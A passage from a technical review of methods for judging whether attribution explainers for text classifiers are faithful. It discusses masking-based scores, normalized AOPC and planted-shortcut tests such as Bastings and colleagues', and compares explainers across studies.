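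A more direct repair is to make altered texts part of the training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this for Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Its training masks a varying share of the tokens, from none to all, and the model learns to restore them. Masking a token afterwards therefore produces a familiar kind of input. The attribution score of a token is the change in the logit ℓ when a mask replaces it:

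score of token i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful, for a given set of changes to the model or its input, if training covered those changes (validity) and the scores predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance (agreement). Most existing classifiers fail on validity because nobody trained them on masked texts. Madsen and colleagues credit earlier work from 2024 with applying masking during fine-tuning, which is when a text classifier would need it.

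Like Hase and colleagues' extra training on shortened texts, this repair cannot be used to explain a classifier that is already in use. A model trained to restore masked words may also predict "hot" from "air balloons", which could give "hot" the same near-zero score that Marg gives it.

Valid masking also does not settle which explainer is more faithful. Suppose the toy classifier, which outputs 0.9 if it finds "great" or "superb" and 0.5 otherwise, was trained with masking. If the score is the change in probability, then for a text containing both words, occlusion gives each word 0 and Shapley gives each 0.2.

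| Change to the text | Actual fall | Fall predicted by occlusion | Fall predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask one of the two words | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mask both words | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Occlusion scores exactly predict the effect of masking one word but get the effect of masking both wrong. Shapley values are exact only for masking both. Using inputs like those the model was trained on makes each measurement trustworthy, but evaluators still have to decide which changes the scores should predict.

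### Scores that depend on the classifier

A comprehensiveness of 0.25 may be excellent for one classifier and poor for another. Edin and colleagues show this with toy models that take four features and output 1 when all four are present. They compute a version of AOPC by removing the features one at a time and averaging the fall in output over the four steps.

If a model adds up four features with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, the correct attribution scores are those weights. Removing the features from the largest weight down lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, which averages to an AOPC of 0.75. For a model with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the correct scores give an AOPC of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a higher AOPC because its model relies mainly on one feature, so the output falls sooner.

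Edin and colleagues then tried every possible order of removal, and added two models in which features interact.

| Toy model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of the last model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the one above it. The highest possible AOPC also varies widely among real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, it was about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. Differences between the two teams' BERT classifiers could therefore explain much of the gap between the AOPC scores they reported for AttCAT on IMDB.

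The proposed repair, normalized AOPC, places each score between the limits for that model and text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Longer texts have too many possible orders to try them all, so Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with a beam search modelled on Zhou and Shah's. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor when it kept five partial rankings at each step. On AG News, it had to keep 1,000 to give stable results.

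Normalization often changed which classifier had the more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compare AOPC across models without it. Normalization had little effect on the ranking of explainers for a single classifier. With comprehensiveness, the rank correlation between the ordinary and normalized results was 0.81 to 0.99 for explainers, depending on the dataset, and 0.25 to 0.93 for classifiers. Normalization cannot change the order of explainers on a single text, because it shifts and scales all their scores by the same amounts. Small changes in the order can appear only when scores are averaged over many texts.

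Normalizing therefore does little to help someone choose an explainer for one classifier. The normalized score also treats the ranking with the best AOPC as perfect, so any flaw in how AOPC alters the text affects it too.

### Unequal amounts of removed text

At a fixed cut-off, ordinary comprehensiveness removes the same number of tokens for every explainer, but soft metrics lack this safeguard. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, studied a version of the soft metrics for language models that randomly keeps or deletes each word's whole embedding, with a probability that depends on the word's score. An explainer that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, which helps it on sufficiency.

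On IMDB reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better in this version), while DeepLIFT kept 20 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.087. Random scores had a higher soft sufficiency than all six established explainers in that comparison. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own explainer, did better than random scores, and it kept 62 words.

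Their π-Soft metrics fix the expected share of words kept at a target π. They raise every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average comes out right:

(1/n) · Σ sᵢ^α = π

Scores of 0.64 and 0.04, for instance, average 0.34. With α = ½ they become 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

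Under the sufficiency version, random scores now came last in all ten combinations of two language models and five datasets. The comprehensiveness version worked less well. On SST-2, it ranked random scores first of nine with one language model and second with the other. This is a serious failure by the standard of diagnosticity, and equalizing the amount of text did not prevent it.

The repair also changes the scores being evaluated. Raising them to a power preserves their order but alters the gaps between them, which soft metrics are meant to take into account. The scores must also lie between 0 and 1, so anyone testing an explainer with negative scores has to choose a way to rescale them. Huang and Chan acknowledge that altered embeddings may still differ from natural text. Their experiment is also tailored, since Grad-ELLM has the best average on the comprehensiveness version for both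 models, and they say Grad-ELLM's design suits soft metrics better than metrics based on the order of a few top words.

### Agreement with another explainer

Some researchers avoid perturbation by comparing a new explainer with an established one. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradient and occlusion scores. Later papers cited closer agreement with such scores as evidence of improvement.

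Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether the established explainers agree with one another. They used the Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two explainers put every pair of words in the same order, −1 if they always put them in opposite orders, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. They ran the comparison on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads the text in both directions. These are some of the averages for SST-2:

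| Pair of explainers | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate SHAP, but on DistilBERT they put only about 52% of word pairs in the same order, barely more than chance. A new explainer therefore could not agree closely with both. High agreement can be just as uninformative. For example, Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, so those two methods are likely to share errors.

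Neely and colleagues add that the correlation can be low even when explanations look alike. In one film-review sentence, nearly all the explainers highlighted "technically", but the average correlation was 0.01 because the measure also counts the order of unimportant words. Their most basic objection is that judging explainers by agreement assumes a single ideal ranking, when several may be faithful. The toy review, for example, has two correct explanations.

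Disagreement is more informative when two methods estimate the same quantity. If Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP used the same baseline and were both accurate, their rankings should nearly match. Their agreement of 0.04 therefore suggests that at least one is a poor approximation on DistilBERT, though it does not show which.

As an alternative, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several explainers and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition about the task, but this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

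### Agreement among metrics

One could also trust a ranking when many metrics agree on it. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* introduces LATEC, a benchmark for measuring how often this happens. It applies 20 metrics to 17 explainers on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, but not on text. Each metric assesses an explanation's faithfulness, its stability under small changes, or its simplicity.

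For each explainer, a statistical test checked whether its ranks varied less across the metrics in a group than random ranks would. On images, the metrics passed this test in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input and two other explainers, averaged over the three groups. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time at the threshold used. For Kernel SHAP and two others, the metrics passed in a large majority of cases. How much the metrics disagreed hardly depended on the model or dataset.

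The LATEC benchmark uses many metrics, ranks the explainers under each one, and reports the average rank and its spread. This reduces the influence of one odd metric, but it cannot remove a fault that most of the metrics share. The three simplicity metrics, for example, hardly disagreed, yet the LATEC paper questions their rankings because they treat every pixel separately and so rated explanations that highlight one compact region as more complex than explanations made of scattered pixels.

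## Tests in which the right answer is planted

Averaging many metrics still leaves the true explanation unknown. Researchers can instead choose in advance which words a classifier will rely on. They add an artificial pattern to the training data, such as a made-up token that appears only in positive texts, and check that the trained classifier uses it. A good explainer should then give that token its highest score. This test doesn't require deleting or masking words, and the classifier has already been trained on texts containing the token.

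### Hybrid documents

An early version of this test used texts in which the right answer was only roughly known. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled the sentences of many test documents, joined them ten at a time and had neural networks classify the mixtures. If a network assigned a mixture to the electronics newsgroup, the word the explainer ranked highest should come from an electronics post.

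They preferred this to using words that people had marked, partly because classifiers use clues that people overlook. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in their newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts. One explainer marked it as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator did not.

On the newsgroup mixtures, choosing a word at random was right about 20% of the time. The gradient's L2 norm was right 79% of the time on a convolutional network but only 25% on an LSTM. The best explainer overall, at 83% to 89%, was LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own variant of LIME, which samples short runs of consecutive words.

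LIMSSE did much worse on the other test, in which a network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural and the explainer should pick out the subject. LIMSSE found the subject in 62% to 67% of correctly predicted cases, no better than always choosing the last word before the verb. DeepLIFT found it in 85% to 91%.

Hybrid documents have a weakness as a test. A positive review also contains neutral and negative sentences, so an explainer can score a hit with a word that had no effect on the decision. Poerner and colleagues accept this but argue that the test can still compare explainers. That holds only if the false hits don't favour some explainers over others.

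### Planting a shortcut and checking that the classifier uses it

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, replaced the rough answer with one they could check. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Copy random examples from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random places, and label each copy as the shortcut dictates, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the original data, which makes it 20% larger. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
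3. Train two classifiers of the same design, one on the original data and one on the enlarged data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
4. Check that the second classifier relies on the shortcut.
5. Run every explainer on the second classifier's predictions for the texts with shortcuts.
6. Compare each explainer's top-scored tokens with the planted ones.

They planted three types of shortcut, using new tokens such as #0 and #1 that occur nowhere in the original data:

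- **Single token.** #0 makes the label negative and #1 makes it positive. "A great, #0 superb film" is negative.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third planted token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token types imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn from real data. Some sentiment classifiers largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", but "3" alone is weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion, and the order of the words matters. Bastings and colleagues also scattered single tokens from the two-token shortcuts through the original examples, without changing the labels, to stop the classifier from relying on one token.

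Step 4 checks that the classifier trained with the shortcut gets close to 100% of the synthetic test set right, and that the classifier trained without it gets about 50%, as they should. Both checks succeeded for an LSTM and for BERT on all nine combinations of three shortcuts and three datasets: SST-2, IMDB, and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Accuracy was at least 99.7% with the shortcut in training and 50% without it.

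The 50% shows that the rest of the text does not predict the label, so a classifier with nearly perfect accuracy must be using the planted tokens. It follows them even when the rest of the review supports the opposite label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the classifiers still work.

The checks show what determines the classifier's decision, but explainers also divide the predicted probability among the words, and words other than the shortcut could still affect that probability. Bastings and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, which makes it even harder for other words to matter more than the shortcut. The results were very similar.

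### Precision by model, shortcut and configuration

If a shortcut has k tokens, the score for one text is the share of the explainer's top k tokens that are planted:

precision = (planted tokens among the top k) / k

Here k is 1 for the single-token type and 2 for the other types. The table gives average precision on SST-2. Random scores reached only 0.06 to 0.10 on the LSTM.

| Explainer | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
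|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient, mean (of the logit) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
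| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient times input finds single-token shortcuts every time on the LSTM but only 29% of the time on BERT. On two-token shortcuts, the gradient's L2 norm is nearly perfect on BERT but scores about 0.5 on the LSTM. Across all nine tests on BERT, the L2 norm scores between 0.87 and 1.00, while the mean of the same derivatives always scores below 0.5.

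LIME rarely scores best, but its scores vary least between models. Averaged over all nine tests, it gets 0.85 on the LSTM and 0.83 on BERT. The L2 norm gets 0.61 and 0.98, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline gets 0.88 and 0.44. However, LIME takes a lot of computation, since it runs the classifier 3,000 times for each text.

An explainer that succeeds on an easy shortcut can fail on a harder one. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input scores 1.00 on the single token and 0.35 on the token in context. Precision also does not show how badly an explainer misses, because 0.5 on a two-token shortcut can mean that it always finds one token and never the other. Bastings and colleagues therefore report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every planted token. For the LSTM and the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm and the mean have similar precision (0.56 and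 0.60), but the reader must go down 13 tokens to find both planted tokens with the L2 norm and 21 with the mean.

BERT's design may explain why the mean does so badly. Before its first layer, BERT subtracts from each embedding the average of its numbers and then rescales it to a standard size. Adding the same amount to every number in an embedding therefore doesn't change the model's output, so the numbers in that embedding's gradient must sum to zero. If the experiment took gradients with respect to the embeddings before this step, their mean was only rounding error. Such errors would tend to be largest for the planted token and positive about half the time, which fits a precision a little under 0.5.

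The rescaling would also hurt gradient times input, which measures the effect of scaling an embedding up or down. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also scales the embedding, and on BERT its precision equals that of gradient times input in all nine tests. This explanation is a conjecture. Bastings and colleagues suggest instead that the L2 norm succeeds on BERT because BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's.

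Other settings mattered too, though not all of them:

- **Baseline of integrated gradients.** On BERT with the single token in SST-2, precision was 0.29 with a zero baseline, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with the padding token. With the ordered pair, the padding baseline got only 0.14.
- **Output that integrated gradients explains.** With the mask baseline and the single token in Wikipedia comments, precision on BERT was 0.69 for the logit and 0.27 for the probability. This choice made little difference to the other gradient explainers.
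- **Number of steps in integrated gradients.** Going from 100 to 1,000 hardly changed the results.
- **Number of altered copies in LIME.** On BERT with the single token in Wikipedia comments, precision was 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000.
- **How LIME removes words.** On BERT with the token in context in SST-2, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion.

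### The dragon and the lizard

Another study from the same year shows how much a configuration can affect the result. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, also planted words in SST-2. In 30% of the training examples, they added "dragon" to positive reviews and "lizard" to negative ones. They then explained a BERT classifier's predictions and counted how often the planted word ranked first.

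The plain gradient found the planted shortcut 12.1% of the time and integrated gradients 13.5%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' own methods, which also look for the training examples that most influenced a prediction, scored between 30.1% and 99.0%. From these figures alone, gradients would seem nearly useless for finding shortcuts.

Both gradient explainers averaged the derivatives for each word. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the mean because, unlike the L2 norm, it can be negative, and because Atanasova and colleagues had reported that it worked well. But Bastings and colleagues blame the mean for the poor scores, since on their simplest SST-2 shortcut the L2 norm found the planted token 99% of the time, which would equal the best of the new methods.

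Averaging probably isn't the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues' averaged gradients found the single token 41% to 43% of the time. The two experiments also planted their shortcuts differently. "Dragon" always agreed with the review around it, so a classifier could often reach the right label without it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not describe checking that their classifier relied on the planted words, and other words may have mattered more in some reviews. Bastings and colleagues did not report rerunning the dragon test with the L2 norm, so it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

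### Classifiers with nothing to find

A planted test can also have no right answer. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on artificial texts with random labels, so no word or position could help predict the class. If an explainer still favoured certain words or positions, there was no basis for that preference in the text.

Each text had 20 tokens. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the last contained 20 different punctuation marks in random order. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and a newer variant, ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 such texts. Accuracy stayed around chance, as expected. They then recorded the position of the token that each of six explainers scored highest in 1,000 test texts.

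An explainer with no preference for position would choose its top token from each of the 20 positions equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the results were from this uniform distribution with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. An explainer that always chose the first token would score 0.92.

| Explainer | BERT, stops and commas | ModernBERT, stops and commas | BERT, 20 different marks | ModernBERT, 20 different marks |
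|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the start of the text. ModernBERT tended to produce weaker preferences for positions than BERT but stronger preferences for particular tokens.

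Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detected none of this. On the texts with 20 different marks, both were close to zero for every explainer, including the plain gradient. This is expected, because removing words that the classifier does not use can't change its output much.

The experiment takes a top token from each explainer even when all its scores are tiny, and a user who saw the scores might notice that none stood out. It also cannot fully separate the explainer's effect on the ranking from the classifier's. A network trained on random labels may still react slightly more to its first input than to the others, and a gradient that shows this would be faithful. But the explainers differed in which tokens they tended to rank highest on the same classifiers, so the classifier cannot be the only source of these tendencies.

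The plain gradient's strong position preference did not carry over to real language. Kamp and colleagues trained the same models to recognize texts about causes and effects, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text consisted of three sentences, all causal or all not, and appeared in all six possible orders, so the top-ranked word should fall in each sentence position a third of the time. In the causal texts, integrated gradients had the strongest position preference on BERT, and Partition SHAP had the strongest on ModernBERT. LIME was the most consistent across training runs.

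### From planted tokens to natural cues

A token like #0 is an unusually clean signal because it has no other meaning, is never misleading, and overrides everything else in the text. Explainers that find it might still miss the weaker cues that classifiers usually combine.

Some natural cues, however, are nearly as strong as planted ones. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup data, the word "Posting" gave away the class almost as reliably as Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts did, and it appeared in 22% of the training examples, compared with about 17% for the shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues' test is therefore a reasonable guide for someone looking for faults of this kind.

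Researchers can also weaken the planted signal. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put real actors' names into film reviews and varied how often each name occurred and how reliably it matched one class. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, as the classifier. When the names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "bad" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. Even a name that occurred in 0.1% of the reviews and matched its class only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

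Weaker signals make the right answer less certain. If the classifier labels a review positive despite the bad actor's name, the name may not be the most important word. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore tested whether an explainer's scores distinguish the planted name from a random name in the same review. LIME distinguished them better than integrated gradients at every frequency they tried. Their own explainer, which traces scores through the network's attention, was about as good as LIME on one measure and better on another. However, they had designed it after studying how the same kind of classifier processed the same kind of shortcut.

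Ordinary words can also serve as the known answer. For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences and trained classifiers to tell them apart. Only the gendered words differ between versions, so explainers should assign their scores to these words. Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT, which conflicts with Bastings and colleagues' ranking, while gradient times input did best on a small attention model. Wilming and colleagues ran every explainer with its default settings, which could account for some of the conflict. Their answer key also lists words associated with the label but doesn't show which of them a given classifier uses.

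No planted word represents every natural cue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) also plants shortcuts of adjustable strength in a text's style and in the concepts it mentions. If a classifier relies on style, there may be no particular word for an explainer to highlight. So failing to find #0 is strong evidence against an explainer for that model and configuration, but finding it is only weak evidence that the explainer would find subtler cues.

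Bastings and colleagues also computed every result from one trained copy of each classifier and a single run. Another copy might have given different numbers, and Kamp and colleagues found that preferences varied between training runs. But the nine tests on BERT used nine separately trained classifiers, and the L2 norm beat gradient times input on all of them, by at least 0.40. The gradient's L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the derivatives, did equally well. On the six tests with two-token shortcuts, these two norms beat every other configuration by at least 0.09. Chance is unlikely to explain such a regular pattern, though it could easily explain differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between two versions of LIME. The whole study took 35 hours of computing on specialized chips, so repeating it would be practical.

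Whoever designs a planted test still chooses the shortcut. Someone who wanted to promote integrated gradients with a padding baseline could plant a single token in SST-2 and report a precision of 0.81 on BERT. With the ordered pair, the same configuration gets 0.10. The protocol does prevent researchers from changing what counts as the right answer to suit an explainer once the classifier has passed both checks. Other researchers can plant their own shortcuts, and Bastings and colleagues released their datasets and models. They also had less reason to choose a flattering shortcut, because they were comparing four established kinds of explainer rather than promoting a new one.

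## What comparisons of existing explainers found

Comparisons of existing explainers should be more trustworthy than tests by an explainer's own inventors, who have a stake in the result. The six main comparisons of this kind on text classifiers appeared between 2018 and April 2026, and they disagree on which explainer is best. The plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, LIME, SHAP and Anchors each rank first on at least one of the measures used.

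### Human judges and simple classifiers

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, trained a logistic regression and a small feedforward neural network on film reviews and on newsgroup posts about Christianity or atheism. The study compared LIME, occlusion and the plain gradient with a random choice of words. One test deleted words from the top of each ranking until the predicted class changed. In another, crowd workers saw a text with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed what the network had predicted, whether or not the prediction was right. These are the results for the neural network:

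| Explainer | Words deleted before the class changed, films (lower is better) | Words deleted before the class changed, newsgroups (lower is better) | Correct guesses by workers, films | Correct guesses by workers, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 68.4% | 88.8% | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 19.7% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 6.6% | 25.9% | 85.1% | 76.1% |
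| Occlusion | 6.4% | 26.6% | **86.8%** | 74.4% |
| Plain gradient | **6.4%** | **22.3%** | 85.1% | **79.0%** |

The plain gradient scored slightly better than the other methods on deletion, while occlusion did slightly better on AOPC. For LIME, the number of altered copies mattered far more than the choice between LIME and the other methods. A researcher who ran only the 500-copy version would have concluded that LIME was much worse than occlusion.

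The workers' guesses agreed only moderately with the deletion tests. The correlation between AOPC and the share of workers who guessed correctly was highest, at 0.37, for film reviews that the network had wrongly labelled negative. For one group of newsgroup posts it was −0.16, although one would expect a positive correlation. In one post from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which are more common in the Christianity group. These words influenced the network, which confidently predicted Christianity, but they meant little to the workers, who read the post and guessed atheism.

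The workers could also do well with bad explanations, because they could read the whole text. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones, workers still guessed correctly for 74% of the reviews that the network had rightly labelled positive, down from 94%.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people three tasks to evaluate explanations. Their classifiers were convolutional networks trained on Amazon product reviews and on abstracts of papers in computer science, mathematics or physics. They compared LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, two explainers of their own and two random baselines. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified,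 and scores ran from −1 (always confidently wrong) to 1 (always confidently right).

- **Spotting the better model.** People saw explanations from a good and a poor classifier and chose the more reasonable one. On Amazon reviews, no explainer did significantly better than random words. On the abstracts, relevance propagation had the highest score, but only 0.12.
- **Guessing the predicted class.** People saw only the top three words or phrases. LIME won clearly, with 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts. Relevance propagation with single words got 0.26 on abstracts, slightly less than random phrases at 0.29.
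- **Checking an uncertain prediction.** People saw evidence for and against a low-confidence prediction and guessed the true class. A method based on decision trees, one of the two new explainers, led on reviews with 0.10. Relevance propagation led on abstracts with 0.17.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had a stake in the outcome because they tested their own explainers. But they name LIME, which is not one of theirs, as the winner of the second task, the only one with large differences, so favouritism probably did not decide the result. LIME's win is not good evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer could do well at this task by choosing words typical of the predicted class, even if the classifier had ignored them.

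Both studies are now mostly history. Neither includes a transformer, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested only one type of network.

*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) also used a simple classifier, a linear support vector machine, which adds up one weight per word. The study compared LIME, SHAP, Anchors and QII on IMDB reviews. QII measures how the output changes when the values of some features are randomized. The study also included global explainers, which describe a classifier's behaviour over all texts.

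When the classifier used the 1,000 most common words, the correlation between the word scores and the effect of altering the words was 0.95 for QII, 0.91 for LIME and 0.78 for SHAP. With 10,000 words, LIME's correlation was 0.92, while SHAP ran out of memory and QII took too long. These figures come from only 50 reviews, and the measure was erratic when the classifier used few words. With ten words, random scores had a correlation of −0.82, although it should have been about 0. In a linear classifier, each word's true contribution is its weight times its count, but Cesarini and colleagues did not compare the explanations with these values.

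Cesarini and colleagues also asked 42 people to classify reviews with and without explanations. Anchors shortened response times the most, so the researchers called it the most useful, but they did not report whether people's answers were right. Yet only one of 39 people trusted Anchors most, while 27 chose a logistic regression trained to imitate the classifier. The regression's explanations used words obviously related to film reviews. The researchers conclude that no explainer suits every purpose.

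### Five properties, three tasks and three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues ran the broadest of the six studies. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on each of three tasks: e-SNLI, film reviews and the sentiment of tweets. For every combination they trained five copies from different random starting weights. They tested LIME, occlusion, Shapley value sampling (which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the words) and three gradient explainers. These were the plain gradient, gradient times input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. They ran each gradient explainer with the mean and with the L2 norm, and measured five properties:

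- **Agreement with people.** How highly the explainer ranks the words that people marked as reasons for the label.
- **Confidence indication.** How accurately the scores predict the classifier's confidence. A regression predicts the confidence from the gap between the scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes.
- **Faithfulness.** How quickly the classifier's F1 falls as a mask replaces 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the top-scored ones. The result is an area under a curve, and lower is better.
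- **Rationale consistency.** Whether two copies of a classifier that process a text similarly, judged by their internal activations, also get similar explanations for it.
- **Dataset consistency.** Whether two texts that one classifier processes similarly get similar explanations.

Atanasova and colleagues then rescaled each of the five properties to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. An L2-norm gradient explainer had the best average in seven of the nine combinations of task and architecture, and LIME had the best in the other two. They concluded that gradient explainers are best for all three tasks and all three architectures, which slightly overstates the result. The gradient explainers also needed little computation. On e-SNLI with BERT, Shapley sampling needed about 330 times as much as the plain gradient.

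They developed none of the explainers they compared, and their study varies the task and the architecture more widely than the other five. Their conclusion therefore deserves more weight than most, but it depends on how they combined the derivatives and the properties. The table shows their results for BERT.

| Explainer | Average of five properties, e-SNLI (higher is better) | Average of five properties, films (higher is better) | Faithfulness, e-SNLI (lower is better) | Faithfulness, films (lower is better) |
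|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 56.05 | 49.26 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 56.05 | 65.84 |
| LIME | **0.809** | 0.604 | 48.14 | 59.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 55.24 | 69.00 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 37.98 | 49.32 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | **0.687** | 38.01 | **49.05** |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 56.98 | 64.47 |
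| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | **37.05** | 50.22 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.468 | 0.236 | 53.43 | 67.68 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.782 | 0.676 | 38.01 | 49.47 |

### Testing the verdict for gradients

On film reviews, random scores have a higher average than four of the nine configurations, including Shapley sampling (0.517 to 0.481). Shapley sampling does worse than random scores on faithfulness and dataset consistency but better on the other three properties: it agrees more with people (0.168 to 0.079), predicts the classifier's confidence with a smaller error (0.071 to 0.130) and has higher rationale consistency (0.234 to −0.035).

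The order of the two averages depends on the rescaling method, which the paper does not specify. A common method rescales each property so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 1. Applying it to the ten rows for film reviews and BERT gives averages of about 0.60 for Shapley sampling and 0.34 for random scores, which reverses their order.

The faithfulness test had little power on film reviews. With BERT, it can't show that any explainer is better than chance. Only the L2 norm of the plain gradient beat random scores, by 0.21, and its results had a standard deviation of about 9 across copies of the classifier. The reviews average 835 tokens, and the test set contains only 199 of them.

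On e-SNLI the faithfulness differences are much larger, but they do not separate gradient explainers from the rest. Gradient times input scores 37.05 with the L2 norm but 56.98, slightly worse than random, with the mean. Switching to the mean also lowers its average over the five properties from 0.796 to 0.364. Guided backpropagation also does much worse with the mean, but the plain gradient hardly changes.

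The software may have taken the absolute value of each derivative before averaging, which could explain the exception. Captum, a widely used library of explainers, does this by default for the plain gradient. The mean would then be the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions, and Bastings and colleagues found that the L1 and L2 norms perform about equally well. This would also explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who chose the mean partly because of these results, scored so poorly in their test with "dragon" and "lizard".

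If so, four of the nine configurations give only the size of a word's influence, and five also give its direction. The size-only configurations are more faithful than all the others in all nine combinations of task and architecture. The apparent advantage of gradients is therefore an advantage of size-only scores.

The poor results for signed scores are hard to explain. Occlusion gets 55.24 on e-SNLI, barely better than random scores, although it chooses words by the effect of removing them. In Nguyen's tests, occlusion was far better than random. The set-up may have put signed scores at a disadvantage, for example through the choice of class to explain, which Atanasova and colleagues do not state for this test. The table may also contain a copying error, since Shapley sampling and random scores have the same mean and standard deviation on e-SNLI (56.05 ± 0.71). The code is public, so a rerun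 could settle both questions.

### Two recent tests on transformers

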